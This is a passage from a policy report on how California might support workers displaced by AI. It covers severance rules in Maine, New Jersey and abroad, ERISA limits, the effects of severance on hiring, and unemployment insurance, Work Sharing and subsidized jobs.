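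These results suggest that AI had not caused mass unemployment in California by the spring of 2026, but they do not rule out smaller losses. According to Blumenfeld, California employers announced 137,050 job cuts for all reasons through November. If AI's share was 21%, as it was nationally, it accounted for about 29,000 of those cuts, or roughly 2,600 a month. A change of that size would be hard to detect in statewide unemployment claims.

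The tracker may also register some layoffs late. For example, the Meta employees who learned on May 20 that they would lose their jobs were still on full pay and would not appear in claims through May. The lab updates the tracker every month, which should help with these delays. The tracker would still miss graduates who have never had a job, because they generally cannot file claims.

The researchers stress that the tracker cannot determine whether AI caused a particular layoff. The rise in the Bay Area could partly reflect technology companies cutting staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The tracker can help the state decide where to send job counselors or training money, but not whether an employer owes a particular worker severance.

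### What employers would do if AI layoffs cost more

A company can currently benefit from saying that AI caused a layoff, because investors may see this as a sign of efficiency. A payment reserved for workers displaced by AI would give the company a reason to deny that AI was the cause.

Suppose a new law required severance of one week's pay per year of service, but only for workers displaced by AI. The California company described earlier lays off 60 people, and suppose they average eight years' service and $1,500 a week in pay. The company would owe $720,000 if it attributed all the cuts to AI, but nothing if it called them a restructuring. It might be able to avoid paying without lying, since most layoffs have several causes and it could cite one other than AI.

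A company could also avoid having job losses attributed to AI by changing when or how it cuts jobs. It could lay people off in the spring, citing a weak market, and install AI software in the fall. It could leave positions empty as people quit. Or it could hand the work to an outside contractor that uses AI, so that the layoff looked like ordinary outsourcing. A law could try to prevent each of these tactics, for example by taking into account any AI software that a company adopts within a year of a layoff. Every such rule would also cover some companies whose layoffs had nothing to do with the software.

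Workers would have the opposite incentive. Someone who only suspects that AI played a role has little reason to argue about it today, but would have a reason if $12,000 depended on the answer. The Labor Commissioner can already examine employers' books under Cal/WARN, and investigators could look for budgets, software contracts and emails about the decision. These investigations would take time, and people who have just lost their pay need money quickly. The investigations might also end without a clear answer, because the records may show that AI was only one of several reasons for the decision.

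Requiring employers to pay severance when they report a technology displacement would probably make the data less reliable too. SB 951's notices will be most useful if employers fill them in candidly, but employers would likely report fewer displacements to avoid the payment. The published totals could then fall even as AI replaced more people.

The state could judge by occupation instead of relying on employers. It might presume that AI displaced anyone laid off from an occupation highly exposed to AI, unless the employer proved otherwise. This would be quicker than investigating each layoff but would produce large errors. A programmer whose start-up ran out of money would qualify, while a warehouse worker replaced by a robot might not.

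### Covering everyone who is displaced

The main alternative, which the order's wording allows, is to pay displaced workers whatever the cause. The state would only have to establish that the employer cut the position, which is much easier than establishing why. A company would gain nothing by hiding the role of AI. All displaced workers would also receive the same help, since they have bills to pay while they look for work whether or not AI replaced them.

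Covering workers regardless of why they lost their jobs would cost more. If employers' stated reasons are roughly right, AI causes about one in five announced job cuts, so covering all of them would mean paying about five times as many people. The extra cost would fall partly on failing businesses with little money left. With a fixed budget, the state would have to offer each person less.

Some people would also object on grounds of fairness. A company that replaces staff with software may become more profitable, which would give it the money to compensate them and arguably a duty to do so, while a store that lays off workers because it lost its lease has gained nothing. Limiting payments to workers displaced by AI would reflect that difference, and it might make companies think harder before replacing people. But the state could use different tests for who pays and who receives. For instance,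 it could tax companies that profit from AI and use the money to support displaced workers, whatever the cause. The state would still have to define an AI company or AI profits, but it would not have to determine the cause of every layoff.

Under a general rule, employers would still have a reason to describe layoffs as dismissals for poor performance, which would not qualify. But a state agency can check that claim more easily than a claim about AI. It can ask whether the company refilled the position and whether it had recorded any problems with the worker's performance before the layoff.

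For severance and similar payments, covering laid-off workers whether or not AI caused the layoff looks like the better choice, even if each person receives less. The evidence on AI's role is good enough to show which occupations and regions to watch, but not to decide who gets paid. Neither this approach nor one limited to AI layoffs would help a graduate who cannot find a first job because companies have stopped hiring. No employer has laid that person off, so any help would have to come from the state.

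## What would a severance requirement look like, and what would it do?

Maine and New Jersey already require severance in large layoffs, whether or not technology caused them, according to Mondaq. Maine's law is more than 40 years old, and New Jersey's took effect in April 2023. Both require one week's pay per year of service. The worker described earlier, who has eight years' service and earns $1,500 a week, would get $12,000.

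California could copy the formula easily. It would be harder to decide which layoffs qualify, whether employers can demand a release of legal claims in return, and who pays if the company has no money. Federal law on employee benefits also rules out some designs.

### Which layoffs would count

New Jersey's *Chapter 423* requires an employer to pay severance when it ends 50 or more jobs at an establishment within 30 days through a layoff, closing or move. The establishment must have operated for more than three years and can include several locations. The law covers employers with at least 100 employees nationwide, including part-timers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

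Maine's law is narrower. The Maine Legislature's *Severance pay due to closing, substantial shutdown or relocation* covers sites with 100 or more workers that close, move at least 100 miles away or carry out a mass layoff. A mass layoff must last at least six months and affect either 500 people or at least 50 who make up 33% of the workforce. Workers also need three years' service to qualify. The California company in the earlier example, which laid off 60 of its 400 workers, would owe severance under New Jersey's law but not under Maine's.

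California could reuse the thresholds in Cal/WARN, including its minimum of 50 layoffs. That would be simple, but it would give companies a strong reason to stop at 49. If the workers average eight years' service and $1,500 a week, 49 layoffs would cost nothing in severance and 50 would cost $600,000.

New Jersey counts smaller layoffs within 90 days together unless the employer can show that they had separate causes. This makes it harder to avoid severance by cutting 30 people in March and 30 more in April. A company can still avoid it by cutting 49 people and leaving other positions empty as people quit.

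### How much employers would pay

New Jersey counts only full years of service, so a worker with 11 months gets nothing. It bases severance on the worker's final rate of pay or three-year average, whichever is higher. Maine also counts partial years once a worker has reached three years, and its definition of a week's pay includes overtime. Neither state caps the weekly wage or the number of years, so an executive with 30 years' service and a $4,000 weekly salary would get $120,000.

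New Jersey employers must also give 90 days' notice. If they give less, they owe each worker four more weeks of pay, which would bring the eight-year worker's total to $18,000. An employer with its own severance policy or union contract pays either the amount set by that agreement or the amount required by law, whichever is greater.

For the company that lays off 60 people, the $720,000 bill would equal 2.3% of a year's wages for its 400 employees. Each eliminated job saves $78,000 a year in wages, so the company would recover the severance in eight weeks, not counting what it spends on software. A payment of this size would help workers, but it would rarely change a company's decision to replace them.

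The requirement would matter most at employers that offer nothing today. Meta already offers more than New Jersey's formula, which gives an eight-year worker eight weeks' pay. Meta's formula gives the same worker 32 weeks, or 23 after the company subtracts the notice period. But AI layoffs have spread beyond companies like Meta. Andy Challenger told Giella that the employers citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products.

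### Legal claims and insolvent employers

Companies usually pay severance in return for a release of claims. A legal minimum would weaken that bargain, because the employer would owe the money anyway. In New Jersey, a worker can give up the required severance only with approval from a court or the state labor commissioner. An employer that wants a release generally has to offer something extra.

California could instead let employers demand a release of legal claims in exchange for the required payment. That would make the law cheaper for employers, since the release would give them legal protection. But workers would have to choose between their severance and a possible discrimination claim. Employers could withhold the payment from anyone who didn't sign, so the law would not guarantee workers a minimum.

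In 2026, New York lawmakers passed a bill that regulates releases without requiring severance, and they expected to send it to the governor before the end of the year, according to Foreman, Paglialonga and Gusmano in *New York Legislature Advances New Restrictions on Severance Agreements*. Workers would get 21 days to consider an agreement, rather than the five business days usual in California, and seven days after signing to change their minds. An employer could not offer better terms for a faster signature, the law firm Fenwick notes, and breaking the rules would void the release.

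Insolvency is a bigger problem, because a failing company is likely to lay people off just when it cannot pay them. Under Maine's law, filing for bankruptcy does not by itself excuse a company, but workers still have to compete with other creditors. Federal bankruptcy law gives wages and severance priority only up to $17,150 per worker, and only for amounts earned in the 180 days before the filing.

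New Jersey's wording may help with the second condition. Its law calls severance "earned in full upon the termination of the employment relationship," even though the amount depends on years of service, so a worker could argue that the whole $12,000 falls within the 180 days, not just the part for the last six months of work. Both states also extend liability to parent companies, which helps if the parent still has money. A public guarantee fund would protect workers more reliably, but other employers or taxpayers would have to finance it.

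### What federal benefits law allows

The main legal obstacle is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). It overrides state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan," and these plans can include severance. Congress wanted to let companies that operate in many states run one benefit plan under one set of rules.

The US Supreme Court upheld Maine's law in *Fort Halifax Packing Co., Inc. v. Coyne* (1987). The company closed a poultry plant in Winslow, Maine, in 1981 and laid off nearly everyone. Under the state's formula, it owed 93 workers between $490 and $11,500 each, about $256,600 in total. The company argued that ERISA left severance to federal law.

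The justices rejected that argument by five votes to four. The majority distinguished a benefit from a plan. A plan needs continuing administration, with someone to decide who is eligible, keep records, manage money and process claims. Maine required one set of payments after one event, which might never happen. Justice William Brennan wrote that to "do little more than write a check" is hardly to operate a benefit plan.

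The company also argued that Maine was interfering with collective bargaining, which federal labor law protects. The Court disagreed, because states may set minimum labor standards and unions can bargain for more.

But in a footnote to the Court's opinion, Brennan warned that a state could not escape ERISA by calling a benefit a one-time payment if paying it regularly would "necessarily" require an ongoing program. A California law that required severance for every displaced worker, including people laid off one at a time, could have this problem, because a large employer would be making such payments all year.

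A Massachusetts case shows how fine the distinction is. The state required companies to pay two weeks' wages per year of service to many workers who lost their jobs within two years after a takeover. The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held in *Simas v. Quaker Fabric Corporation of Fall River* (1993) that ERISA overrode the law. Workers could lose their jobs at different times, and each had to qualify for unemployment benefits, which could involve a dispute over misconduct, so the employer would have needed a system for deciding who was eligible. In 1999, a magistrate judge recommended that a court find a Rhode Island takeover law preempted too, according to the US District Court for the District of Rhode Island's *United Paperworkers Intern. Local 1468 v. Imperial* (1999).

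California falls under a different federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. In *Bogue v. Ampex*, a 1992 case that the Massachusetts judges found persuasive, the Ninth Circuit held that a company's severance promise to executives was an ERISA plan because the company had to decide whether each executive had received an offer of "substantially equivalent employment." But five years later, in *Velarde v. PACE Membership Warehouse*, it found that deciding whether a worker had been fired for cause involved too little discretion to create a plan, according to a correction to *Rodowicz v. Massachusetts Mutual*.

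Under these rulings, a California law would be fairly likely to hold up in court if it simply required one lump sum, set by a fixed formula, after a closing or mass layoff. Monthly payments or continued health coverage would look more like a plan. So would a payment limited to workers displaced by AI, because the employer would have to judge whether technology had replaced each person. That judgment is already hard to make, and requiring it could also make the law easier to strike down.

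Even copying New Jersey's law carries some risk. It excludes workers who are offered a job within 50 miles with "equivalent status, benefits, pay" and other terms. Deciding whether a job is equivalent is close to the judgment that caused trouble in *Bogue*. California could reduce the risk by dropping the exclusion or replacing it with a mechanical test, such as whether the worker accepted another job with the company.

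The New Jersey rule has not had a full test in court. The ERISA Industry Committee, which represents large employers on benefits policy, sued before the rule took effect. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2020) asked a federal court to declare that ERISA "expressly preempts" the rule. The court ruled in April 2023 that the group lacked standing, the right to bring that lawsuit, according to the law firm Jones Day (2023). The court did not decide whether ERISA overrides the rule, the National Law Review reported, so an affected employer could bring its own challenge.

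Maine also added mass layoffs to its law in 2015. The version the Supreme Court upheld in 1987 covered only closings and relocations. A layoff that may or may not last six months can require more tracking than a closing, which is clearly a single event, so *Fort Halifax* does not settle the question for the current law.

California could avoid some of these problems by creating a state fund, financed by employers, to pay severance. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit upheld CalSavers, California's retirement savings program, partly because the state runs the program and employers mainly pass on workers' contributions. Unlike CalSavers, a severance fund would draw on employers' own money, through a tax or fee that lawmakers would have to approve. But employers would not have to administer benefits, the burden that concerned the Court in *Fort Halifax*.

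### Spain, Great Britain and Germany

For the foreign comparison that Newsom's order requests, Spain, Great Britain and Germany are useful cases because they set severance in different ways.

Spanish law requires employers that cut a job for economic, technical, organizational or production reasons to pay the worker 20 days' wages per year of service, up to 12 months' wages. The rule covers individual dismissals as well as mass layoffs. If a court finds the dismissal unjustified, the rate for more recent service rises to 33 days per year, up to 24 months' wages. A public wage guarantee fund, FOGASA, pays the severance, within limits, if the employer is insolvent.

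Great Britain requires employers to pay severance to laid-off workers with at least two years' service. A worker gets half a week's pay for each year of service below age 22, one week for each year from 22 to 40 and one and a half weeks for each year from 41, with a maximum of 20 years. For dismissals from April 2026, the weekly wage used in the calculation is capped at £751, or about $1,000 at $1.33 to the pound, so a third of the example worker's wage would not count. The government pays the statutory amount if an insolvent employer cannot.

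Germany has no general right to severance in a layoff. In companies with more than 20 employees, a works council elected by employees can negotiate a "social plan" when the employer makes major cuts. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee can usually impose one. Plans often weigh age and family responsibilities as well as length of service. Half a month's pay per year of service is a common starting point, although strong works councils get more. In a bankruptcy, German law limits the total for all dismissed workers to two and a half months of their pay, and generally to a third of the assets available to ordinary creditors.

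The table below applies each rule to the eight-year worker, assuming an age between 30 and 40. It also includes pay during the minimum notice period, because a country with low severance may require long notice.

| Rule | Severance | Pay during notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California today | $0 | $12,900 | $12,900 |
| California with New Jersey's formula | $12,000 | $12,900 | $24,900 |
| New Jersey | $12,000 | $19,300 | $31,300 |
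| Maine, if the site closes | $12,000 | $19,300 | $31,300 |
| Great Britain | About $8,000 | $12,000 | About $20,000 |
| Germany, at half a month per year | $26,000 | $19,500 | $45,500 |
| Spain | $34,200 | $3,200 | $37,400 |

Britain's severance is lower than New Jersey's for this worker, though a worker aged 41 or over for all eight years would get about $12,000, the same as in New Jersey. A Californian laid off with 30 colleagues would get neither the severance nor the required notice that British workers would get.

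Germany's approach lets each workplace choose its own balance between money, retraining and saving jobs. It would be difficult to copy in California because few private employers have anything like a works council. Spain's formula is easier to copy, but it also covers individual dismissals, which would increase the ERISA risk. Britain's wage cap fits American law more easily because it is a mechanical rule. It also limits what highly paid workers receive, and they are more likely to have savings or a private severance package.

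### Would employers hire fewer people?

Employers often object that a company will hesitate to hire someone if it will have to pay to lay that person off. The economist Edward Lazear set out this objection and the best reply to it in *Job Security Provisions and Employment* (1990). He argued that, in theory, severance need not affect hiring because wages can fall to offset it. The worker accepts slightly lower pay now in return for a payment later, and the total cost of the job stays the same.

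The adjustment could be small. Under New Jersey's formula, each year of work adds one week's pay to a worker's possible severance. If one worker in five eventually leaves through a qualifying layoff, the expected cost is roughly a fifth of a week's pay for each year of work. For someone earning $1,500 a week, that is about $6 a week, or 0.4% of wages.

Several things can prevent this wage adjustment. An employer cannot cut the wage of someone already at the legal minimum, and a union contract may fix pay. Workers may not accept lower wages if they need the cash now or doubt that the company will pay the severance. Lawyers' fees and administrative costs also make the job more expensive without giving the worker anything in exchange for lower wages. Companies could not easily reduce the pay of people they hired before the law passed, so at first those workers would gain at their employers'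 expense. Some companies might rush to lay people off before the law took effect.

Lazear then looked at data from 22 developed countries over 29 years and concluded that wages did not fully adjust. He estimated that requiring three months' pay for workers with ten years' service would reduce the share of people in work by about 1%. This is weak evidence about California because countries that changed their severance laws often changed other policies too, and later economists found his result sensitive to the data and methods. New Jersey also requires less than the rule he studied, since a worker with ten years' service gets ten weeks' pay, and only in a large layoff.

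Comparing workers or companies within one country gives better evidence. Marco Leonardi and Giovanni Pica, in *Who Pays for It?* (2013), studied a 1990 Italian reform that made unfair dismissals more expensive for firms with fewer than 15 employees but not for larger ones. Wages fell for young workers, blue-collar workers and people changing jobs, but barely changed for older and white-collar workers, who had more bargaining power. Wages can therefore adjust to the cost of job protection, but the cuts may fall mostly on the workers with the least bargaining power.

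American evidence mostly concerns lawsuits over firing. From the 1970s, courts in many states began to let workers sue if an employer had implicitly promised them job security. *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2006), by David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab, found that this change reduced state employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7%. Lawsuits are unpredictable and can cost a company far more than they bring the worker. A fixed severance payment should discourage hiring less than the risk of a lawsuit does, because an employer can calculate the payment in advance.

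A severance law could also encourage the automation it responds to. If dismissing workers becomes more expensive, a company may buy software instead of hiring them. Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler found some support for this in *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007). After state courts expanded protection against firing, manufacturing plants used more capital per worker. But employment also grew strongly, which the theory did not predict, and the economists called their findings tentative.

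Companies can also hire people whom the law does not cover. For many years, a quarter or more of Spanish employees worked on temporary contracts, partly because ending those contracts cost less. A California law that covered only employees could lead some companies to use more contractors and outside firms.

New Jersey's formula requires little enough severance that its effect on hiring would probably be modest. The objection is stronger against a law as generous as Spain's, especially if it covered every dismissal. Economists could help measure the effect by comparing New Jersey employers just above and below 100 employees before and after April 2023. California's labor agency could commission that study for much less than a mistaken law would cost.

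### How severance affects the search for work

David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber examined what workers do with severance in *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior* (2007). At the time, Austrian workers who lost their jobs after three years with an employer received two months' pay, while those with slightly less service received nothing. The economists used records of more than half a million job losses to compare workers with just over and just under three years of service. The two groups were otherwise similar, so any difference in how quickly they found work would most likely come from the severance pay.

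Austrian workers who received severance found jobs at a rate 8% to 12% lower than those who did not. For someone who would otherwise search for 20 weeks, that means roughly two more weeks of searching. The payment was close to the eight weeks' pay that New Jersey would require for the example worker, so the comparison is useful, although Austria's unemployment benefits and job market are different.

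Severance probably lengthens the job search by letting some people without savings wait rather than take the first job they can find. Workers keep the money even if they start a new job the next day, so it does not reward them for staying unemployed. But the longer search did not lead to noticeably better jobs, so the case for severance is mainly that it helps people pay their bills after losing work.

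### New workers would get little

Severance based on length of service favors people who have been with one employer for a long time. The reason for favoring them is that they can have large, lasting earnings losses when they are displaced. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, found that Pennsylvania workers with at least six years' service who left struggling companies had long-term earnings losses averaging 25% a year. For someone who had earned $78,000, that would be $19,500 every year, compared with a single $12,000 payment under New Jersey's formula.

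But AI may hit newer workers first, and they would get very little severance. Someone with one year's service at $1,500 a week would get $1,500 in New Jersey and nothing in Maine. A severance requirement could even make it slightly harder for graduates to find a first job, since a company that wants a smaller staff can avoid paying severance by hiring fewer people.

German research suggests this concern is realistic. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing employment mainly by reducing opportunities for young people entering the workforce. Existing workers often stayed at their factories and took on new tasks. New service jobs made up for the manufacturing losses overall. The study did not test severance, and factory robots differ from AI software.

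California could add a minimum payment, such as four weeks' pay for everyone on top of one week per year of service. The one-year worker would then receive $7,500 and the eight-year worker $18,000, and the cost of the earlier 60-person layoff would rise from $720,000 to $1.08 million. To add the minimum without raising the total cost, the state could lower the rate for each year of service or cap the weekly wage used to calculate severance.

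Austria made a more thorough change in 2003, requiring employers to pay 1.53% of each new employee's wages into an individual account that the worker keeps when changing jobs. Eight years of contributions on a $78,000 salary would come to about $9,500 before investment returns. Workers build up money from early in a job, even if they don't stay long, and an employer's bankruptcy does not wipe out what it has already paid in. But the company pays the same amount whether or not it lays anyone off, so the accounts don't discourage layoffs. Requiring private employers to run such accounts would also invite an ERISA challenge, so California would probably have to manage them itself.

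### Bills on AI layoffs

Searches in early December 2026 found no bill in Congress or any state that clearly requires severance specifically for AI layoffs. They could have missed a provision in a longer proposal, such as the New York State Senate's *Automation displacement protection act*. Another New York bill would require severance in plant closings and relocations, whether or not AI is involved, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*.

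Most state proposals would give workers notice and time to adjust. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4576* (2026) would require notice and a "transitional employment period" for workers displaced by AI. The House version would require employers to offer workers a chance to learn new skills and to give 90 days' notice before introducing technology that could displace jobs. HR Dive reported that employers could lose their state contracts and have to pay up to $10,000 per employee for violations. A similar bill in the New York State Senate would require employers with at least 50 full-time workers to provide notice and a transition period, with civil penalties for violations.

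Staying on the payroll for 90 days is worth more to the example worker than New Jersey's severance, but only if the worker is still employed and paid throughout. It also helps a new worker as much as a long-serving one on the same wage. Employers may prefer it to severance because they get work in return.

Other bills would have the government pay instead. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* describes a New Jersey proposal for 26 more weeks of unemployment benefits for people displaced by AI. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills in Congress on AI and jobs in the year to March 2026. More followed that fall. Many recent proposals focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under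 new bill linked to AI fears* (2026) describes one that would expand unemployment insurance, and Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced another that would have AI companies finance a trust fund for workers.

### Severance in union contracts

Some unions have negotiated severance specifically for jobs lost to technology, which no legislature has yet required. In 2023, the Culinary Workers Union won contracts at large Las Vegas casino companies that give workers $2,000 per year of service if technology or AI eliminates their jobs. A worker with eight years would get $16,000, regardless of wage. This flat rate favors lower-paid staff. A housekeeper who earns $900 a week would get more than twice what New Jersey's formula would pay.

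West Coast dockworkers made a similar bargain in 1960. Their union accepted labor-saving machinery, and employers agreed to put about $5 million a year into a fund for the workers. The fund supported guaranteed earnings and early retirement, and it paid $7,920 to eligible workers who retired after 25 years. The union got this money in return for accepting the machinery, but a laid-off worker without a union rarely has anything valuable to offer an employer in exchange.

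A union contract can also work better than a statute for settling what caused a layoff. If the casino blames falling business and the union blames new software, the union can demand information and take the dispute to an arbitrator. The union also has lawyers and staff who know the workplace. A worker without a union would have to gather the evidence alone.

In the preamble to his order, Newsom wrote that existing union contracts often include "consultation, consent, and compensation" when employers adopt new technology. The labor agency's review of collective bargaining was supposed to identify what other workplaces could learn from these contracts. But only about one in seven California workers belongs to a union. For most of the rest, any guaranteed severance would have to come from an employer's own promise or a new law.

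## Which kinds of income support could help, and how well do they work?

Severance is a single payment, but the drop in a displaced worker's pay can last for decades. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next 20 years, the men lost earnings worth about 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. For the worker in the earlier example, who earned $78,000 a year, those losses would come to about $109,000 and $218,000.

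In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (2010), Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek found smaller losses among displaced workers in Connecticut. The workers' earnings fell by about a third at first and were still 12% to 15% lower six years later. Both studies cover layoffs from before ChatGPT. People displaced by AI might do worse if other employers also need fewer workers in their occupation.

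Executive Order N-6-26 names two kinds of income support for LWDA to examine, Work Sharing and subsidized employment. LWDA could also recommend wage insurance or higher unemployment benefits, although the order asks for neither.

| Support | Named in the order? | Who pays | Who gets little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Only as a source of data | Employers, with state taxpayers covering interest on the program's debt | Contractors, people never hired, many immigrants |
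| Work Sharing | Yes | Employers, through the same tax | Temporary staff, contractors, people already laid off |
| Subsidized employment | Yes | Government, sometimes with the employer | Most people who are not on public assistance |
| Wage insurance | No | The federal government, in the program that ended in 2022 | People who cannot find a new job, contractors, people never hired |

### Unemployment insurance

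California's Employment Development Department calculates unemployment benefits from a worker's highest-paid quarter in a 12-month "base period," normally the first four of the last five completed quarters. To qualify, a worker must have earned at least $1,300 in that quarter, or at least $900 in that quarter and 1.25 times that quarter's earnings over the whole base period, according to the department's *How Unemployment Insurance Benefits Are Computed*. The worker must also have lost the job through no fault of their own and be looking for another.

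The unemployment benefit is half the worker's regular wage, up to $450 a week for up to 26 weeks, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2024), which advises the Legislature on the budget. The state's directory page for the *Employment Development Department (EDD)*, updated in December 2025, still lists $450 as the maximum. For a worker who earned $1,500 a week, half would be $750, but the cap reduces the benefit to $450, or 30% of the old wage. After an unpaid first week, this worker could collect at most $11,700.

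Legislators set that maximum in 2001. The Legislative Analyst's Office calculated that the maximum would have reached $765 by 2024 if it had kept up with inflation, enough to pay this worker the full $750. About half of California's workers now earn too much for the benefit to replace half their wages, up from about 30% when the current levels took effect.

Even partial benefits help households maintain their spending. In *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019), Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used bank records to show that households cut spending by about 12% when benefits ran out, even though they could predict the date. *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle* (2012), by Johannes Schmieder, von Wachter and Stefan Bender, examines the common objection that longer benefits encourage people to delay taking a job. It found a modest effect in Germany, where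 each extra month of available benefits lengthened time out of work by about a tenth of a month. At that rate, 26 more weeks of benefits would keep people out of work two or three weeks longer.

A bigger weakness is that only about 40% of unemployed Californians receive benefits. Many of the others don't qualify, for example because they quit. But some eligible people never apply because they think they are ineligible, or because their employer told them they were. Employers have a reason to discourage claims, because their tax rate rises when their former workers collect benefits. The Legislative Analyst's Office reports that some employers dispute every claim, including valid ones.

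Claims appear to be more common after AI layoffs. The California Policy Lab estimated that about 58% of workers affected by announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs at six large employers claimed benefits within 10 weeks, according to TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker, finds no statewide layoff surge*. Some of the others may have found work quickly or still been on their employer's payroll.

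Independent contractors generally cannot claim unemployment insurance, so a freelance translator who loses every client to software gets nothing. According to the California Budget Center's *Revitalizing Unemployment Insurance in California*, the program also excludes more than a million immigrant workers. A graduate who has never had a job has no wages on which to base a benefit. Congress temporarily covered contractors and other self-employed people during the pandemic, which shows that covering them is possible, but the emergency federal programs had widespread fraud.

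### The unemployment fund's debt

California would struggle to raise unemployment benefits because it cannot pay for the current ones. Employers pay a tax that averages 3.5% on the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, or about $250 a year per worker. The limit is the lowest that federal law allows, and California has not raised it since the 1980s. The state borrowed about $20 billion from the federal government during the pandemic to keep paying benefits, and the tax has not brought in enough since to repay the loan.

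The unemployment insurance fund's debt was $21.7 billion at the end of 2025, and the EDD expected it to reach $22 billion by the end of 2026, according to CalTax's *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026). CalTax, a taxpayers' group, notes that 22 states took these loans and only California has not repaid them.

Employers are repaying the loan through a federal surcharge that rises by 0.3 percentage points each year the debt remains, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Each increase adds $21 per worker, so the 1.5% surcharge expected for 2026 would cost $105 per worker. Coniglio (2026), in *California and Virgin Islands May Face Credit Reduction for 2026*, warned that a separate penalty could raise the rate to 5.3%, or $371 per worker, unless California obtained a waiver. Searches in early December 2026 did not find the outcome.

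CalTax also wrote that employers "have paid $5.97 billion in higher taxes" because of the debt. That figure appears to include taxes they had not yet paid, because it equals the about $2.4 billion collected for 2023 through 2025 plus the EDD's projections for 2026 and 2027.

State taxpayers cover the interest because federal law bars California from using unemployment taxes for it. The California Department of Finance's *Amendment to and Addition of Various Budget Bill Items* estimates the 2026–27 payment at $668 million. The same money could pay about 57,000 people the maximum benefit for 26 weeks.

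The Legislative Analyst's Office proposed taxing the first $46,800 of wages at 1.9%, so the employer of the $78,000 worker would pay $889 a year. It also proposed refinancing the state's loan, with employers and taxpayers each repaying half. Employers resist paying much more. Rob Moutrie of the California Chamber of Commerce told CalMatters (2025) that a large tax increase alone was "not the solution" and that the state should also address eligibility and fraud. Fraud is a weak explanation for the debt, because the Legislative Analyst's Office found that it occurred in the temporary federal programs and did not contribute to the state's loan.

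The current tax also does little to discourage layoffs. If the example company lays off 60 people and each collects the maximum, the fund pays out $702,000. The company still has 340 employees, so each percentage point added to its tax rate costs it only $23,800 a year. Between 10% and 40% of employers already pay the top rate, so further layoffs cannot raise their rate, and other employers cover the difference.

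The proposal from the Legislative Analyst's Office would instead base tax rates on whether a company's workforce grows or shrinks. That would give employers less reason to fight claims. It would also raise taxes on a company that uses AI instead of replacing workers who leave, even if it never lays anyone off. But it would also raise taxes on a company that shrinks because it is losing customers.

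### Work Sharing

The California Employment Development Department's *Work Sharing Program* (2023) gives an example in which a company cuts 25 people's hours by a fifth instead of laying off five. Each person earns $800 a week instead of $1,000 and receives a fifth of a $450 benefit, or $90, for a total of $890. The benefits total $2,250 a week, the same as for five laid-off workers. The total loss of income is also the same, but 25 people lose $110 each instead of five losing $550 each.

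Higher-paid workers recover a smaller share of their lost wages. If the worker earning $1,500 has hours cut by a fifth, wages drop to $1,200 and the program adds only $90, for a total of $1,290, or 86% of the old income. The worker still loses much less than they would if unemployed, and keeps the job and any health insurance that comes with it.

To use the program, an employer must cut hours and wages by 10% to 60% for at least two employees and at least 10% of its workforce or of a unit. Any union must agree. Health and retirement benefits generally must continue, which makes shorter hours more expensive for the employer than layoffs. Temporary, seasonal and leased workers cannot take part, according to the California Employment Development Department (EDD)'s *Work Sharing Information for Employers FAQs*. Plans last a year, and the EDD can approve new ones "until the program is no longer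 needed."

Two of Work Sharing's conditions make it a poor fit for workers displaced by AI. The California Employment Development Department offers the program to businesses whose "production or services have been reduced." An insurer that uses software to process the same number of claims with less labor has not reduced its services, so it may not qualify. The department also forbids employers to use the program "as a transition to a layoff." This prevents employers from using it to give people a year of shorter hours in which to retrain or look for other work before their jobs end, which might be its most useful role here.

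European research partly supports the program's cautious approach to permanent job losses. *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023), by Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais, examines Italy's version during the Great Recession, comparing companies that were eligible with those that were not because of their size and industry. The subsidies cut hours sharply and kept many more people employed. But less productive companies were more likely to take part, which reduced the long-term value of Italy's program to workers. When a slump persisted, the subsidies also slowed workers' moves to stronger companies.

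Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found in *When Short-Time Work Works* that the French subsidies saved jobs only at companies whose revenue had fallen steeply. At other companies, they only reduced hours. A company that adopts AI may have rising revenue, so the subsidies might not save jobs there. Neither study tested shorter hours combined with training for a different occupation.

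LWDA's task is to raise awareness and enrollment. Searches in early December 2026 found no current count of participants, so it is hard to say how far enrollment could grow. More publicity would probably help employers with a temporary drop in business. To help with jobs that AI is eliminating permanently, the state would have to change the rules, for example by allowing a planned transition if workers spend the lost hours in training. It would need to limit how long such plans last, or the fund could subsidize permanent part-time work.

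### Subsidized employment

The two subsidized employment programs that the order mentions mainly serve low-income people. Under CalWORKs, counties place parents who receive cash aid in subsidized jobs. San Francisco's JobsNOW reimburses private employers for part of the wages of people they hire through it, and also offers jobs at public agencies and nonprofits.

Many displaced workers would not qualify for CalWORKs. A laid-off programmer without children would not be eligible, and one with children may have too much in savings at first. To cover these workers, LWDA would have to recommend wider eligibility or a separate program.

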